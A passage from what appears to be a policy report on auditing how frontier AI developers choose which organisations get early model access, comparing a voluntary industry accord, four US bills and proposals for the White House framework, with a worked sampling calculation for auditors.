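The accord also applies only to companies. OpenAI's auditor might ask why OpenAI proposed a particular partner for early access, but could not require an official to explain an objection to another partner under the White House's unpublished framework. Michael Kratsios attended the December meeting about the deadlines. His office had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but the audits would not examine its part in that decision. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although both had offered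 Mythos Preview through their cloud platforms.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Mascellino pointed out that it created no new regulatory requirements, and the December commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors report to the board committee, and the reported text does not require anyone to publish their findings.

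A voluntary arrangement has the advantage of speed. A company can hire an auditor in weeks, and a board can order a change the day after it reads a bad report. If one committee member asked for a list of rejected applicants, managers would have trouble refusing. But a board committee is part of the company, so its review wouldn't count as an outside audit, even if its members had no other ties to the business.

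### Who should be allowed to audit

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. Desai (2026) argued in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit if companies had to use accredited assessors. Desai's examples are still persuasive. An evaluator might agree to examine only a small part of a system, or might review controls it had helped design. The same conflict would arise with access decisions if an identity-checking company audited its own checks.

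Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships, publish their criteria and have their work independently reviewed. These are good rules, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can still switch to a more lenient one the following year. Self-certification would make this worse. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that under a bill with no licensing for auditors, they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

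The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A judgement about a security firm is harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney, but the six companies could easily pay into a shared fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

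An independent auditor also needs confidential information. Proposals for auditing AI developers range from a brief examination of one system to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception. An auditor of access decisions probably wouldn't need to be at the developer all year, as long as staff couldn't rewrite the files before each visit. The auditor would rarely need the model's weights, which removes one of the main security objections to outside audits.

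Auditing access decisions may be easier than auditing the safety of models. OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI law includes third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that these audits and several other requirements depend on prerequisites that the blueprint leaves unstated. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. But to check whether a developer treated two security firms alike, an auditor can compare both firms' files with the published rules, which is similar to what auditors of government grants and contracts have done for decades. Access auditors would need a technical expert for some cases, such as an applicant that says it can't do its work with a weaker model, but they could start before anyone had agreed on how to audit the models themselves.

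### The four bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the original version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act, and three House members, one of them a Republican, have written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October.

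None of these bills had become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Who could stop a dangerous model | Who would examine it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Licensed private organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | The Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations |
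| MONITOR Act | The Commerce Department, which must approve a model before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The commerce secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | Private evaluators that certify themselves |

All four would deal with whether a model is too dangerous to release. The developer would still mostly choose which organisations get it first, although some of the new powers could give officials a say.

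The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly independent audit of any developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. These developers would also have to publish a safety framework. If Anthropic's framework explained how it vets users of Mythos, an auditor could presumably check whether Anthropic had followed that procedure. A developer could avoid that check by leaving vetting out of its framework, unless the law or the regulator required the framework to cover it.

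The same version would have GAO report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audited (*Congress moves at tech pace*). GAO is well suited to this because it has already found that agencies in the pathogen programme were overseeing their own laboratories. The reports might also show whether developers tended to replace auditors who criticised them.

The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, including its use within the company that built it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. That power might include deciding who can use the model. In June Howard Lutnick lifted the ban on Mythos 5 only for organisations on a list he could change at any time. The bill might give a secretary firmer legal ground for issuing such a list. The yearly audits wouldn't cover the list,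 because they would examine the developer and not the secretary.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Trahan's revision as the least prescriptive of the three congressional bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The Act's effect on access would depend heavily on what counts as a release. If giving a model to 50 selected companies counts, the Commerce Department would have to approve a programme like Project Glasswing before it started. If it doesn't, a developer might share a model only with chosen partners for a year without ever applying for approval.

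The department might also approve a model only for use by certain organisations. Officials would then be choosing who got access, as they appear to have done with GPT-5.6, though a formal licence would make their role harder to deny.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. They would probably see a model before any outside partner received it. They might notice if the sales department interfered with the vetting of partners, but their job would be to test the model.

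The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. This might encourage more careful vetting, but it would also give developers another reason to reject applicants they are unsure about. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, although the secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. By comparison, Anthropic released four versions of Mythos in seven months.

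Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

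Hashim fairly sees the bill as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government, though the June export order gave Anthropic good reason to want protection. A judge would probably have demanded the evidence that Lutnick's first letter left out. But the department might need days to assemble a convincing case while an attacker was already using the model. Unless the law also limited export controls, officials might be able to avoid the court by sending another is-informed letter.

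The draft would do much less for organisations that Anthropic itself turns away, because the court would review only the government's attempt to stop a model. The draft would also prevent the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. If nobody turned out to be examining access decisions, Congress would probably have to pass another law. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

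Campaigners for stronger laws have also focused on auditing models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits of AI models. They did not ask for audits of who receives the models, although ARI had helped organise a separate letter a week earlier about the secret White House framework.

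### Proposals for the White House framework

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) comes closer to dealing with access. It proposes two changes to how the government carries out Executive Order 14409. The federation reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models cross it, and objects that no outsider could catch a mistake.

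Its first proposal is for the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of MITRE, operate under long-term government contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

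This would avoid having developers pay their own auditors, but the centres would be much less independent of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, funds several of them. The NSA itself sponsors one that the federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre's staff may be excellent at judging a hacking test, but they would be checking the work of an agency that funds them.

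Under the second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. A water company might qualify by showing how many people depend on its systems. Published criteria would help applicants and give an auditor a standard for checking each decision. However, the research centres would assess models and the tests for them, so the government would still need to appoint someone to examine the choice of partners. GAO would be a better candidate because it works for Congress and already audits export licensing.

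### How many files an auditor would need to read

Suppose a developer has given 200 organisations access to a less restricted model, and 5 of the grants were improper because staff waived a requirement for a friend or a large customer. An auditor who examines 30 of the 200 files at random has about a 56% chance of picking at least one of the 5 improper grants. The scenario is invented, and the calculation is this report's own.

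The auditor misses the problem only if all 5 improper grants are among the 170 unread files. The probability of this is (170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197) × (166/196), or about 44%. If the auditor reads 90 files, the same calculation with 110 unread files gives about 5%. The auditor therefore needs to read about 90 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one improper grant. At an hour per file, that is just over two weeks of work for one person.

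Rarer abuses are much harder to find. If only one of the 200 grants was improper, an auditor who read 30 files at random would have a 15% chance of finding it, and would need to read 190 for a 95% chance. The auditor should therefore also pick out suspicious cases, such as approvals where a manager overruled the vetting staff. But the auditor can't use those cases to estimate how common improper grants are overall, so a random sample is still necessary.

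The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise an improper grant from its file. If the files have so little detail that the auditor recognises only half of the improper grants, the chance of finding at least one in 90 files falls from 95% to about 72%. If the files give no reasons, the auditor may learn almost nothing even from reading all 200.

Reading more files doesn't help if the developer supplies an incomplete list. If the developer first removes the 5 improper grants, an auditor can read all the remaining 195 and find nothing wrong. The auditor should therefore start with the accounts that can use the model and check that each one has a file. For refusals, the auditor could compare the developer's list with the automatic emails it sent to applicants.

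The list also needs to include refusals, so that the auditor can compare them with the grants. If 500 organisations applied for those 200 places, the list would need to include the 300 that were refused.

| Applicants | Applied | Admitted | Refused | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing large customers | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 400 | 120 | 280 | 30% |

An auditor who saw only the grants would find that 60% of them went to organisations that were not large customers, which looks fair. An auditor who also saw the refusals would find that large customers were far more likely to be granted access. Large companies may have had better security, so this would not prove favouritism. The auditor would need to compare large customers with other applicants that submitted similar evidence. If the developer admitted a large customer whose security certificate had expired and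 refused a hospital network for the same fault, it would need to explain the difference.

### The seven questions for the accord and the bills

1. Who decides? The accord leaves access decisions where they are. Under the bills, developers would normally keep choosing their partners, but the Commerce Department could gain influence through licence conditions or emergency restrictions.

2. Are the criteria public? The accord does not set any for choosing access holders. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards, but for models. The federation's proposal for trusted partners is the most relevant, and it would cover only partners that the government helps to choose.

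3. Is there a decision record? An audit under the FRONTIER Act could create one if it covered vetting. The July version would give the regulator unredacted copies of audit reports but exempt them from freedom of information requests, according to PolicyRisk. This would protect partners' secrets. It would be better to publish the number of refusals and the grounds for them separately, as the pathogen programme does.

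4. Is there a use log? The companies promised to monitor their models during deployment, which normally requires some record of use. The accord as reported does not specify how long they should keep it, so an auditor who arrived in January might find that Anthropic had already deleted most of its log from November.

5. Can a refused party appeal? A developer can usually ask a court to review an agency's order unless Congress has limited that right, as it has for export controls. A hospital that a private company turned away would have a much weaker case. Staff who saw an unfair decision might not have an official route to report it either. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

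6. When does access end? The December deadlines are for hiring auditors and setting standards, and do not limit how long a partner can use a model. Hashim and colleagues do not mention an expiry date for blocking orders in any of the three congressional bills. Without one, an emergency restriction could outlast the emergency.

7. Who outside checks the decider, and with what sanctions? The accord would bring an auditor into each company but leave any penalty to the company's board. The July FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors broad immunity from lawsuits, with a narrow exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An auditor who carelessly missed an improper grant would therefore have little to fear from a court, and the government would have to rely mainly on its power over the auditor's licence.
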